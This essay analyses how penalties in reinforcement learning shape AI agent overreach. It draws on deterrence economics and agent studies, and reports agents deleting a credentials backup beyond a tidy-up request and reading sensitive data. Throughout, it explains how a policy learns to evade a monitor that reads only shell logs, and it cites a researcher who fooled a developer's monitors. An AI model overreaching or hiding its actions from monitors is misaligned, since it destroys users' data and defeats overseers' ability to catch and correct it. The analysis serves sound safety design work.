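# Random and predictable detection: when penalties for overreach teach an AI restraint and when they teach concealment

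## What overreach is and how a penalty changes a trained policy

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task on its own by running commands, editing files or using online services. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Agents sometimes overreach, meaning they take more access or liberty than a task allows. Developers can subtract points whenever a check detects overreach. This penalty can teach an agent either to stay within its task or to overreach in ways that checks miss, depending largely on how the checks work.

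Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested agents that work on a programmer's own files. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old backup that holds the only copy of a database address and an access key for a live system. A careful agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files, which removed the trash as the user asked but also destroyed the credentials. Three of the four agent products given this request deleted the backup.

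Overreach means taking actions, access or resources beyond what the assigned task authorizes. For computer work, Qu and colleagues count an operation as overreach if the user did not authorize it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something (a file, a running process, a network connection) or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as private keys or command histories. An agent that considers deleting a backup but doesn't delete it has not overreached.

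An action can be overreach even if it causes no harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to suggest which emails to delete but deletes several itself. The emails were only promotions, but the user had asked for suggestions. Being technically able to delete a file is also different from having permission to delete it. Even reading can be overreach. In the simulated working day that Yan (2026) built for a user study in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, two of the seven overreaching actions only read financial data or personal messages.

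Overreach is common. Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials over 500 scenarios, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of its trials. The same model overreached in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, a product that stops to ask before it continues, so the rate depends on both the model and the software around it. It also depends on wording. On a smaller set of 76 paired scenarios, removing a paragraph that spelled out the limits of the user's consent raised the rate for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 from 3.9% to 15.8%. The effect of wording may be largest in scenarios picked by hand. With another model, the gap shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when the researchers varied four other features of the scenarios at the same time.

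Newer models still overreach. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported overreach in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, settings and software. On matched tasks, it was 17.9% when the forbidden action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, so a penalty applied only to visible damage would leave much of the overreach unpunished.

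### Overreach and hiding are separate quantities

An agent can go far beyond its task openly, or go slightly beyond it and lie about it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, therefore scores overreach and deception on separate axes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes deception as covering the steps an agent took "to avoid detection or conceal evidence of its actions". Breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) counts as overreach, while erasing evidence, or choosing a method because it is less likely to be noticed, counts as deception.

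METR first assembled its catalogue of agent incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The catalogue held 44 incidents in June 2026, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written after a break-in in July 2026, still gave that count. In 25 of the incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs. The report mentions a tentative plan to repeat the exercise late in 2026.

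These numbers show that the two quantities can diverge, but not how often they do. Eighteen of the incidents are those METR found most interesting in its own tests, two came anonymously from companies, and the other 24 came from public documents, mostly system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. No agent in the catalogue wiped its logs, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that did so successfully would be less likely to be included. METR says it cannot rule out worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

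The definitions also differ. METR measures how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond its scope, and it sets the tiers on both axes by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. To work out what a penalty does, we need a measure of overreach that doesn't depend on how well anyone is watching and requires no assumption about what the agent knew.

### How training acts on a score

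In reinforcement learning a policy is the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions, given what it observes. In a language model the rule is stored in billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, which together fix the probability of every possible output. Policy-gradient methods change the parameters in a loop. The model attempts a task several times, with some randomness, so that the attempts differ. A grader scores each one. The algorithm compares each score with a baseline, often an average of other scores (GRPO, a widely used method, takes the average over a group of answers to the same prompt). It then shifts the parameters so that attempts above the baseline become more likely and attempts below it less likely. For one attempt $y$ at a task $x$, the shift is

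$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\bigl(R(y)-\bar{R}\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$\theta$ is the policy's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces attempt $y$ given $x$. The term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. $R(y)$ is the attempt's score, $\bar{R}$ is the baseline, and $\eta$ is a small step size. An attempt that scores exactly the baseline leaves the parameters unchanged, while one that scores far above it shifts them a lot.

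The formula has no term for why an attempt scored well. When an attempt scores above the baseline, the update raises the probability of everything the agent did in it, including which files it deleted, which tool it used, and how it described its work afterwards. Over many attempts, a feature unrelated to the score is reinforced about as much as it is discouraged, so the effects roughly cancel. A feature that correlates with higher scores keeps being reinforced, whether or not it caused them.

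Suppose the grader in the tidy-up task gives 1 point for clearing the trash and, because of a flaw, 1 more for removing the backup. A monitor, a program that flags suspected overreach, subtracts 2 points when it detects that the backup is gone. This monitor reads only the commands the agent types into the shell, the computer's text interface. Real monitoring can have this gap. Qu and colleagues had to add a second recording channel to their test because a log of shell commands misses whatever agents do through their built-in tools for reading and editing files.

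In the first of three attempts, the agent is careful, clears only the trash, and scores 1. In the second, it deletes the backup with a shell command, the monitor flags it, and the score is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. In the third, it empties the backup with its built-in editing tool, the monitor doesn't flag it, and the score is 2. The average is 1, so training neither encourages nor discourages the careful attempt, and it makes the shell deletion less likely and the edit-tool deletion more likely with equal weight. The agent stays about as likely to destroy the backup, but it shifts from the shell command to the editing tool.

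Raising the penalty from 2 points to 4 does not remove the problem. The scores become 1, −2 and 2, and the average falls to one third. The careful attempt is now above average, so training pushes toward leaving the backup alone. But the edit-tool deletion is now 1⅔ points above average, up from 1, so the update reinforces it more strongly than before.

The agent doesn't need to know that a monitor exists for this to happen. It may have picked the editing tool by chance. The update requires only that the attempts vary and that the score correlates with some of that variation. An agent that reasons about monitors can make the problem worse, because it will produce evasive attempts more often and so give training more of them to reinforce.

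### Restraint, concealment and the two parts of detection

Restraint is a reduction in actual overreach, whether or not anyone is looking. Concealment is a change that makes detection less likely but leaves the overreach in place. The move from the shell to the editing tool is concealment, even if the agent has no concept of hiding anything. Concealment is broader than METR's "deception" because it doesn't require knowledge on the agent's part, and narrower because a lie counts only if it makes detection less likely.

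A penalty requires that a person or program examine the case and recognize the overreach in it. The audit rate $q$ is the chance that the case is examined, and the recognition rate $r$ is the chance that the examiner recognizes the overreach, given an examination. The chance of detection is their product, $p = qr$.

Either factor can fail alone. METR reviewed 44 incidents and judges that routine monitoring "could catch all of them if applied", which would make the weak point whether anyone examines the case. Yan found something closer to the opposite in a group of people without a professional software background, who wrote standing rules for an agent and mostly chose to have it ask them each time. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went through, 133 of them after a participant had seen a prompt and approved it. Some participants may have noticed that the action went beyond the request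 and not minded, so the figure may overstate how often recognition failed, but it still shows that examining an action doesn't guarantee that overreach will be caught.

Recognizing overreach also depends on what the examiner can see. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. According to METR, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

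The distinction matters because a developer can set the audit rate by drawing cases at random, whereas the recognition rate depends partly on what the overreach looks like, which the policy influences. It also matters when interpreting results. Suppose an agent overreaches in 20% of runs, and a monitor examines half of all runs and recognizes 80% of the overreach it examines. The monitor will flag 8% of runs. If that figure later drops to 4%, the agent may be overreaching half as often, or it may be overreaching as often as before but in forms that the monitor recognizes only 40% of the time.

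The table gives the symbols for the rest of the argument, with their values in the tidy-up example at the lighter penalty.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the tidy-up example |
|---|---|---|
| $o$ | amount of overreach | 1 (the backup) or 0 |
| $b$ | benefit to the score per unit of overreach | 1 point |
| $F$ | penalty per unit when a check catches it | 2 points |
| $q$ | audit rate | 1, since the monitor reads every shell log |
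| $r$ | recognition rate | 1 for a shell command, 0 for the editing tool |
| $p = qr$ | detection chance | 1 or 0, depending on the tool |
| $v$ | visibility of the overreach, from 0 to 1 | 1 for a shell command, 0 for the editing tool |
| $c$ | cost coefficient of concealment | 0, since the editing tool is no harder to use |

A policy that overreaches by $o$ gains $bo$ and loses $pFo$ on average. Under random detection, the chance $p$ of being caught for a given amount of overreach depends on nothing else that the policy does or observes. The expected penalty then depends only on how much the policy overreaches, and a short proof shows that a large enough penalty selects restraint. Under controllable detection, $p$ also depends on features of behavior that the policy can change, such as visibility, so training partly pushes the policy to change those features while it continues to overreach.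 When checks are predictable, the policy can tell beforehand from the schedule, place or context which cases will be checked, so it can hold back in those cases and overreach in the others.

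## Why random detection selects restraint

Suppose the detection chance $p$ is the same for all overreach. Leaving out the points for the task itself, which are the same either way, an attempt's average score is its benefit minus its expected penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = bo - pFo = (b - pF)\,o$$

Each extra unit of overreach changes the average score by $b - pF$. If the detection chance $p$ is above the break-even value $b/F$, this change is negative, so the best-scoring amount of overreach is zero. If $p$ is below $b/F$, more overreach always scores better.

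Visibility, $v$, does not appear in the equation. An open attempt and a covert attempt that overreach by the same amount have the same average score, so the penalty does not lead training to favor either. Nor does it favor any order of steps or any wording of the agent's final message. If hiding has any drawback, such as extra steps that sometimes break the task, the covert attempt scores lower and training makes such attempts less likely.

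A real policy overreaches by different amounts in different attempts. Because the score is linear in $o$, the policy's average score is $(b - pF)$ times its average overreach. Two policies with the same average overreach therefore have the same average score, however else they differ, so training can raise that score only by changing how much the policy overreaches on average.

### The tidy-up task with a random check

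If each unit of overreach earns 2 points and carries a penalty of 8 when a check catches it, then $b = 2$, $F = 8$ and the break-even chance of detection is 2/8, or 0.25. At $p = 0.3$ the expected penalty is 2.4 points per unit, which is more than the unit earns, so overreach falls. At $p = 0.2$ the expected penalty drops to 1.6 points, less than the unit earns, and overreach grows.

In the tidy-up task, suppose the developer now compares the folder before and after a random 30% of attempts, instead of reading only shell commands. This reveals the loss whichever tool the agent used. Destroying a backup then scores 2 points in 70% of cases and a net −6 in the other 30%, for an average of −0.4. The careful attempt scores 0. If careful attempts, shell deletions and edit-tool deletions are equally common, the overall average is about −0.27. The careful attempt is 0.27 above it and each kind of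 deletion is 0.13 below, so training discourages both kinds equally and the agent gains nothing by switching tools.

If the developer checks only 20% of attempts, the average for each kind of deletion becomes positive, at +0.4, and training reinforces both. The penalty has failed to discourage overreach, but it hasn't taught the agent to hide anything. The developer can also see the failure, because the check still catches a fifth of all overreach. If overreach rises from 10% of attempts to 50%, flags rise from 2% to 10%, and the developer can respond by raising the penalty or checking more often.

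These figures are averages over many attempts, and rare penalties make the training signal noisy.

### Becker's model of crime

The calculation comes from the economics of law enforcement. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. An offender gains $Y$ and, with probability $p$, suffers a punishment equivalent to losing $f$. The expected utility is

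$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y)$$

where $U$ is the value the offender places on an outcome. For someone who is risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average, this reduces to $Y - pf$. Such a person responds only to the product of the probability and the punishment, so halving one and doubling the other makes no difference.

People may not be risk neutral. Becker cited the common view among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, which in his model implies that offenders like risk. The policy-gradient update, by contrast, weights each attempt by its score, so over many attempts a 30% chance of losing 8 points has the same effect as a certain loss of 2.4. GRPO complicates this by also rescaling the scores within each group.

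The penalty also has a different purpose from a legal fine. The encyclopedia entry *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) gives the standard formula for a fine when the chance of detection is fixed, which is the harm divided by that chance, and traces it to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. With this fine, people offend only when they gain more than others lose, and the theory counts such offenses as acceptable. A developer who wants no overreach at all has to set $F$ above $b/p$, where $b$ is what the overreach adds to the score, not the harm it does. Harmless overreach therefore needs as large a penalty as harmful overreach that earns the same number of points.

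Becker's model also suggests that if offenders are risk neutral, an authority can save money by checking very rarely and fining very heavily, because checks are expensive and fines are cheap. In law, what offenders can pay limits the size of the fine. A developer can subtract any number of points, so noise sets the limit instead. To keep the example's break-even point, a developer who checks 1% of attempts needs a penalty of 200 points per unit.

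Becker's theory does not assume "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation", and later work removed the calculation altogether. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, modeled a large population in which each person either violates a rule or complies. From time to time people meet at random, and one may copy the other if the other has done better, with a probability that grows with the difference. Nobody needs to know the inspection rate. In the notation used here, the share $x$ of violators changes as

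$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,x(1-x)\,\bigl[\,b - p\,(b+F)\,\bigr]$$

where $k$ sets the speed. Violation spreads when the bracket is positive and dies out when it is negative. The bracket contains $b + F$ because a violator who gets caught in this model loses the gain as well as paying the fine. That lowers the break-even chance to $b/(b+F)$, which is 0.2 in the example instead of 0.25. A grader that cancels the benefit of detected overreach, on top of the penalty, can therefore manage with fewer checks.

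In one version of Kolokoltsov and Passi's model, people choose how much to violate, and the fine is proportional to the amount. The break-even inspection rate is then the same for every amount, and at exactly that rate people do equally well whatever amount they choose. This makes the threshold abrupt. Even if a developer underestimates $b$ only slightly, and so sets the penalty slightly too low, training will keep increasing overreach for as long as more is available.

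Reinforcement learning works much like this kind of imitation, with attempts in place of people. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived a similar equation for GRPO when the grader makes random mistakes, and coding experiments reproduced the change of direction it predicts. In their model, when several good behaviors score equally well, GRPO eventually concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. If the same holds for overreach when checks are too rare, overreach that is mostly open at the start should stay open.

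### Why the expected penalty must grow with the overreach

The derivation assumed that twice the overreach brings twice the penalty. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, explained why penalties have to grow with the offense. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, the thief may as well take $5,000. Stigler used the term marginal deterrence for the requirement that each further step carry a further penalty.

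The table compares a penalty of 8 points per unit of overreach with a flat penalty of 8 points for any amount of overreach, when $b = 2$ and $p = 0.3$.

| Overreach | Benefit | Average score, 8 points per unit | Average score, flat 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 units | 4 | −0.8 | +1.6 |
| 5 units | 10 | −2.0 | +7.6 |

Under the flat penalty, overreach gains more points than it loses once it exceeds 1.2 units. The result of training then depends on where the policy starts. If the policy overreaches only slightly, training pushes it back to zero. If it already overreaches by three units, it loses 2 points for every unit it gives up and the penalty doesn't shrink, so training pushes it to overreach more.

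Something similar seems to have happened with California's "Three Strikes" law, which imposed severe sentences on repeat offenders. Iyengar's *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* found that the law made punishment depend less on the severity of the crime. Among offenders eligible for a third strike, the probability of committing violent crimes rose by 9 percentage points.

Flat penalties are also used in language-model training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Yu et al. (2026) by default subtracted a fixed amount whenever a monitor's score crossed a threshold. This amount equaled the reward for a correct answer, 3 points in their coding tasks, and they also tried half and double that. A fixed penalty is reasonable for reward hacking if an attempt either cheats or doesn't. It is riskier for overreach, because an agent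 that has already deleted one file it shouldn't have could delete forty more with no added penalty. Yu et al. also tried a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, which runs from 0 to 1. But this score measures how suspicious an attempt looks to the monitor, and an agent can do a lot of damage without looking very suspicious.

The expected penalty has to grow with the size of the overreach, and a flat fine can achieve this if larger overreach is easier to catch. If the detection chance rises by 0.3 with each unit, a flat fine of 8 points gives an expected penalty of 2.4 points for one unit and 4.8 for two, the same as the proportional penalty at a constant detection chance of 0.3. The match ends at about 3.3 units, where detection becomes certain and the expected penalty stops rising. Beyond 4 units, the AI again gains more from overreach than it loses to the fine.

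Detection that depends only on the amount of overreach still counts as random, since it gives no form of overreach an advantage over another. But it can leave some overreach in place. If the fine is proportional to the overreach but the detection chance is only 0.1 times the number of units, the average score is $2o - 0.8o^2$, which peaks at 1.25 units. Training will bring a policy down to that level and hold it there, because checks rarely catch small amounts of overreach.

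### How false alarms change the result

So far the checks have never penalized innocent work. Real detectors do. Their false positive rate, written here as $p_0$, is the share of innocent cases they flag, and their true positive rate is the share of real violations they flag, which is $p$ in this argument when they cover every case. Consider attempts that either overreach by one unit or not at all, with one verdict for each. An honest attempt loses $p_0F$ on average, and an overreaching one nets $b - pF$. Training therefore selects restraint only when

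$$(p - p_0)\,F > b$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $F = 8$, overreach fell in the earlier example. If the detector also flags 10% of honest attempts at random, overreaching adds only $(0.3 - 0.1) \times 8 = 1.6$ points to the expected penalty, and overreach grows. To reverse this, the developer has to raise the penalty above 10 or the true positive rate above 0.35.

Legal economists reached the same result. Polinsky and Shavell, who credit the point to Ivan Png, explain that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence because they narrow the gap between the punishment offenders can expect and the punishment innocent people can expect. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, add that at the margin a wrongful conviction weakens deterrence as much as a wrongful acquittal does. The same difference appears in machine learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026),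 a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, shows that random errors scale the learning signal by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

False alarms also penalize honest work. If every honest attempt at a task has the same chance of a false alarm, the penalty doesn't affect the choice among them, because the baseline falls by the same amount. But the more an agent does, the more chances there usually are for a false alarm. Suppose each legitimate file edit has a 10% chance of being wrongly penalized 8 points. Each edit then loses 0.8 points on average, and training discourages any edit that earns less than that. Raising the penalty to 10 points to deter overreach raises the average loss to 1 point. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same problem in law, where mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities.

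Some false alarms don't shift the break-even point. In *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, Lando (2006) distinguished mistakes about an act from mistakes about identity. A person might go to prison for someone else's crime whether or not they commit one of their own, so that risk cancels out when they decide. Garoupa and Rizzolli replied to Lando, defending the traditional view that wrongful convictions lower deterrence.

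Both kinds of mistake can occur in training. If a monitor gives one verdict on a doubtful deletion, a false alarm is a mistake about the act, and the relevant gap is 0.2, as above. If the false alarm comes from an unrelated network connection and the penalties add up, the agent runs that risk whether or not it deletes the backup. The honest attempt then averages −0.8 and the overreaching one −1.2, a difference of 0.4, the same as without false alarms. In an intermediate case, the two alarms are independent but the grader subtracts at most one penalty per attempt. The detector flags 37% of overreaching attempts and 10% of honest ones, and the gap of 0.27 is barely enough to deter. A developer can skip this analysis by measuring how often the detector flags whole attempts with and without overreach, then multiplying the difference by the penalty.

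This all assumes the false alarms are random. If a detector raises them mostly over shell commands, for instance, the agent can avoid them by using other tools.

### Random is different from unpredictable

A detector that always catches overreach selects restraint even though it is completely predictable. In the example, the agent loses 8 points for every 2 it gains. A random check doesn't have to be secret either. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each record. The employee may know these probabilities but not which record the hospital will pick, and chooses the most profitable violation or, in one version, none. Blocki and colleagues argue that audits, like good encryption, should work "despite being publicly known". Knowing the probabilities doesn't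 help the employee avoid an audit if they are the same for every record, but if some records are less likely to be audited, the employee can look at those instead.

A surprise audit, on the other hand, may be easy to evade. Suppose a developer randomly selects half of all attempts after they have finished, so the agent can't predict which ones, but then reads only the shell log. With the same recognition rates as before, the chance of detection is 0.5 for a shell command and 0 for the editing tool. Deleting the backup through the shell averages −2 points, while emptying it with the editing tool earns +2. Training will therefore favor the editing tool even though the audits are unpredictable.

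Penalties therefore teach restraint or concealment depending on whether the policy can influence or anticipate the chance of detection. The table shows what training acts on in each of the three cases.

| Detection | What the chance depends on | Example | What training pushes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At most the amount of overreach | Comparing the whole folder before and after, in attempts drawn by lot | The amount of overreach |
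| Controllable | How the agent overreaches | Reading only the shell log | The amount, and how visible it is |
| Predictable | Something the agent can observe beforehand | Checking only one of two folders | The amount, separately in each folder |

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for faulty graders in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error random if, once the correct verdict is fixed, it depends on neither the task nor the model's answer. In their experiments, random errors mostly just delayed training. They call all other errors systematic, and warn that a model may learn to trigger or avoid them. The systematic category covers both controllable and predictable detection, and some detectors are both controllable and predictable. For example, if a monitor reads only shell commands in one folder, an agent can escape it by switching tools or by overreaching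 in another folder.

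## What changes when the policy can affect its chance of being caught

An agent that can switch from the shell to the editing tool has two ways to lose fewer points. It can overreach less, or it can overreach where the monitor doesn't look. To see how training divides its pressure between the two, let the detection chance $p(o,v)$ depend on both the amount of overreach and its visibility. Let $C(v)$ be the points that hiding costs, for example because a roundabout method sometimes breaks the task. The average score is then

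$$J(o,v) = b\,o - p(o,v)\,F\,o - C(v)$$

Policy-gradient training moves the policy, on average, in the direction that raises this score fastest. The pressure on overreach and the pressure on visibility are the slopes of $J$ in those two directions:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial o} = b - F\,p - F\,o\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial o}$$

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = -F\,o\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial v} - C'(v)$$

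The push toward hiding is $F\,o\,\partial p/\partial v$, the penalty times the amount of overreach times the sensitivity of detection to visibility. The term $-C'(v)$ pushes toward openness, because hiding loses points. Under random detection the sensitivity is zero, so only the push toward openness remains.

The tidy-up task fits this pattern, except that the detection chance changes all at once instead of gradually. Switching from the shell to the editing tool lowers it from 1 to 0, which gains $F$ points. This is why doubling the penalty from 2 to 4 doubled the gap between the two deletions.

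The push toward hiding has $o$ as a factor, so the more a policy overreaches, the more training in concealment it gets. The push and the deterrent both have $F$ as a factor, and if $p = q\,r(v)$, so that only recognition depends on visibility, they also share the audit rate $q$. Doubling the penalty or the audit rate therefore doubles both the pressure to overreach less and the pressure to hide. To change the balance between them, the developer has to make recognition depend less on the form of the overreach.

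No single parameter in a language model controls only overreach or only visibility. Each parameter affects both a little, and its update is the sum of the pushes on the two quantities, each weighted by how much the parameter changes that quantity.

The remaining term, $F\,o\,\partial p/\partial o$, adds deterrence when larger overreach is easier to see. One more deletion then risks its own penalty and also makes the earlier deletions easier to catch. This is why overreach settled at 1.25 units in the earlier example, where the detection chance was 0.1 times the number of units. At 1.25 units, the detection chance is only 0.125, half the break-even value, so the ordinary deterrent $Fp$ is 1 point per unit. The extra term adds $8 \times 1.25 \times 0.1 = 1$ point, and together they equal the benefit of 2. Hiding can weaken this extra deterrent too. If the detection chance is visibility multiplied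 by some function of the amount, halving visibility halves both terms.

### A test that needs only a diagram

A developer seldom knows these slopes before training. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a cruder test that requires knowing only which variables affect which. The developer draws a causal influence diagram, with one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility (here, the score) and others for whatever lies between. Arrows run from causes to effects.

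Their test looks for what they call an instrumental control incentive, meaning that influencing some variable $X$ is a tool for getting utility. Take an agent that follows an optimal policy, and imagine that $X$ alone takes the value it would have had under a different decision $d$, while everything else stays as it was. Call the resulting utility $U_{X_d}$. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and given what the agent observes,

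$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\,]$$

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to influence a variable $X$ if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system has a possible incentive to change the opinions. The designers can remove that path by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks.

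In the tidy-up task, an arrow runs from the agent's action to the visibility of the deletion, another from visibility to detection, and a third from detection to the penalty. This path can give the agent an incentive to control visibility. Comparing the whole folder before and after removes the arrow from visibility to detection. If hiding is penalized, visibility still affects the score, but in a way that favors openness. Choosing attempts at random and then reading only the shell log leaves the arrow from visibility to detection in place.

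Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Its accuracy also depends on how well the developer knows what affects what. A developer who mistakenly believed that every deletion went through the shell would draw no path. The criterion also concerns optimal policies, whereas training acts on the current policy, and the worked example below includes a case where the criterion's prediction differs from the effect of training.

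A control incentive does not imply a wish to deceive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes such incentives from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, although both require the same kind of path in the diagram.

### A worked example

Suppose the detection chance simply equals visibility and the cost of hiding rises with its square:

$$J = b\,o - v\,F\,o - \frac{c}{2}(1-v)^2$$

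with $b = 2$ and $c = 10$. This is an illustration with convenient numbers, not an estimate for any real system. Open overreach, at $v = 1$, has no hiding cost. Complete concealment, at $v = 0$, costs 5 points however much overreach it covers. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial o} = b - vF, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = c(1-v) - F\,o$$

Assume for now that visibility adjusts much faster than overreach. For any given amount of overreach, visibility then settles where its slope is zero, at

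$$v = 1 - \frac{F\,o}{c}$$

or at 0 if $Fo$ is larger than $c$. Putting this value into the slope for overreach gives $b - F + F^2 o/c$. Training reduces overreach only while that expression is negative, which requires a starting point below

$$o^* = \frac{c}{F}\left(1 - \frac{b}{F}\right)$$

Below $o^*$, each reduction in overreach encourages further reduction, which favors the developer. As overreach shrinks, the policy gains less from hiding it, so visibility recovers and each remaining unit of overreach carries a higher expected penalty. Above $o^*$, overreach and hiding increase together, because hiding gives further overreach a net benefit and further overreach makes hiding more worthwhile.

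Training reaches restraint only if overreach starts below a limit, which is 1.25 units at $F = 4$, 1.2 at $F = 5$ and 0.94 at $F = 8$. The limit peaks at $F = 2b$, which is 4 here, and raising the penalty further lowers it. If a policy currently overreaches by one unit and the penalty is 4, visibility settles at 0.6. An extra unit then adds $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$ points of expected penalty, more than the 2 points it earns, so overreach falls to zero. With a penalty of 8, visibility settles at 0.2 and an extra unit adds only 1.6 points of expected penalty, so overreach grows. Once it reaches 1.25 units, the policy hides completely and the penalty no longer affects it.

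The result depends on visibility adjusting faster than overreach. If overreach instead adjusts much faster and the policy starts in the open, visibility stays near 1 while overreach changes. An extra unit of overreach then loses the full 8 points, and overreach reaches zero before the policy has learned to hide. With nothing left to hide, hiding only loses points, so visibility returns to 1. The outcome in this case depends on whether visibility starts above $b/F$, the usual break-even chance. A larger penalty helps because it lowers $b/F$.

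Between the extremes, the equations are linear and have an exact solution. The table gives the largest starting overreach from which a fully visible policy still reaches restraint. "Same speed" means one step of training moves each quantity by the same multiple of its slope.

| Penalty per unit | Visibility much faster | Same speed | Overreach ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.75 |
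| 4 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 2.59 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.35 | 2.89 |

Raising the penalty from 5 to 8 still does slight harm when the speeds are equal, but every increase in the table helps when overreach changes ten times faster. For a real agent, the speeds depend on what it already does. If some of its attempts already use the editing tool, training can quickly shift it toward that tool. If hiding takes a long sequence of steps that the agent almost never produces by chance, visibility will change slowly.

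### Why the total cost still rises

Overreach does not bring a smaller loss under a penalty of 8 than under a penalty of 4, though the column where visibility moves fastest may suggest that it does. The losses for one unit of overreach, once visibility has settled, are as follows.

| Penalty per unit | Visibility | Expected penalty | Cost of hiding | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
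| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Between 5 and 8, the expected penalty falls, but the cost of hiding rises by more. Stanley (1995), in *Radar Detectors, Fixed and Variable Costs of Crime*, proved that this has to happen for any single offense. An offender facing a low fine can always hide as thoroughly as one facing a high fine and pay no more in total, since the hiding costs the same and the fine is smaller. If the offender chooses differently, it is because another option costs even less. So the total cost under the low fine can't exceed the total cost under the high one.

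In the worked example, the total cost of overreaching by $o$ is $Fo - F^2o^2/(2c)$ until concealment is complete. Its slope with respect to the penalty is $vo$, which is never negative. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) explains this with the envelope theorem. An offender who has already chosen the best level of hiding gains nothing from a slightly different level, so a small rise in the penalty changes the total cost only by its direct effect.

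The slope of the total cost with respect to overreach is $Fv$, which can fall as the penalty rises. At one unit of overreach it equals the expected penalty, so it falls from 2.5 points to 1.6 as the penalty rises from 5 to 8. An agent that makes one all-or-nothing choice between zero and one unit compares the benefit of 2 with the total cost. It refrains at every penalty in the table, by the widest margin at 8. A gradual learner already at one unit compares the benefit of a little more overreach with the slope. At a penalty of 8 the benefit is larger, so it overreaches more. If at most two units are available, the best policy at that penalty is not to overreach at all, yet training from one unit moves away from it.

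Which description fits a language model depends on how much its attempts vary. Suppose some attempts at a task involve no overreach and others involve one unit of well-hidden overreach. At a penalty of 8, the careful attempts score 0 and the others score −2.8, so training directly reinforces the careful ones. The gradual description applies when nearly all attempts involve about one unit of overreach, because training then has no careful attempts to reinforce and can only compare slightly more overreach with slightly less.

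Raising the penalty eventually stops helping, even for an all-or-nothing choice. In the example, complete concealment lowers the agent's reward by a fixed 5 points. An agent that can take more than 2.5 units of overreach gains more than 5 points from them, so it does better to take them and hide everything, however large the penalty is.

### Hiding that can be used again

Stanley's paper began with the author's brother, Jeff, who bought a radar detector when the penalty for speeding went up and then sped more than before. In the numerical version, a driver has two chances to speed, one worth 40 and the other worth 10, and each trip takes effort valued at 1. The police always catch a speeding driver who has no radar detector. A detector costs 15 and lowers the chance of being caught to 30%.

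At a fine of 10, the driver does best without the detector, speeding only on the trip worth 40 for a net gain of 29. At a fine of 20, that plan would net 19, while buying the detector and speeding on both trips nets 21. The higher fine therefore doubles the number of offenses, though the driver's net gain still falls from 29 to 21, as the proof implies. At a fine of 40, the driver still buys the detector but speeds only once, and at 100 the driver stops speeding.

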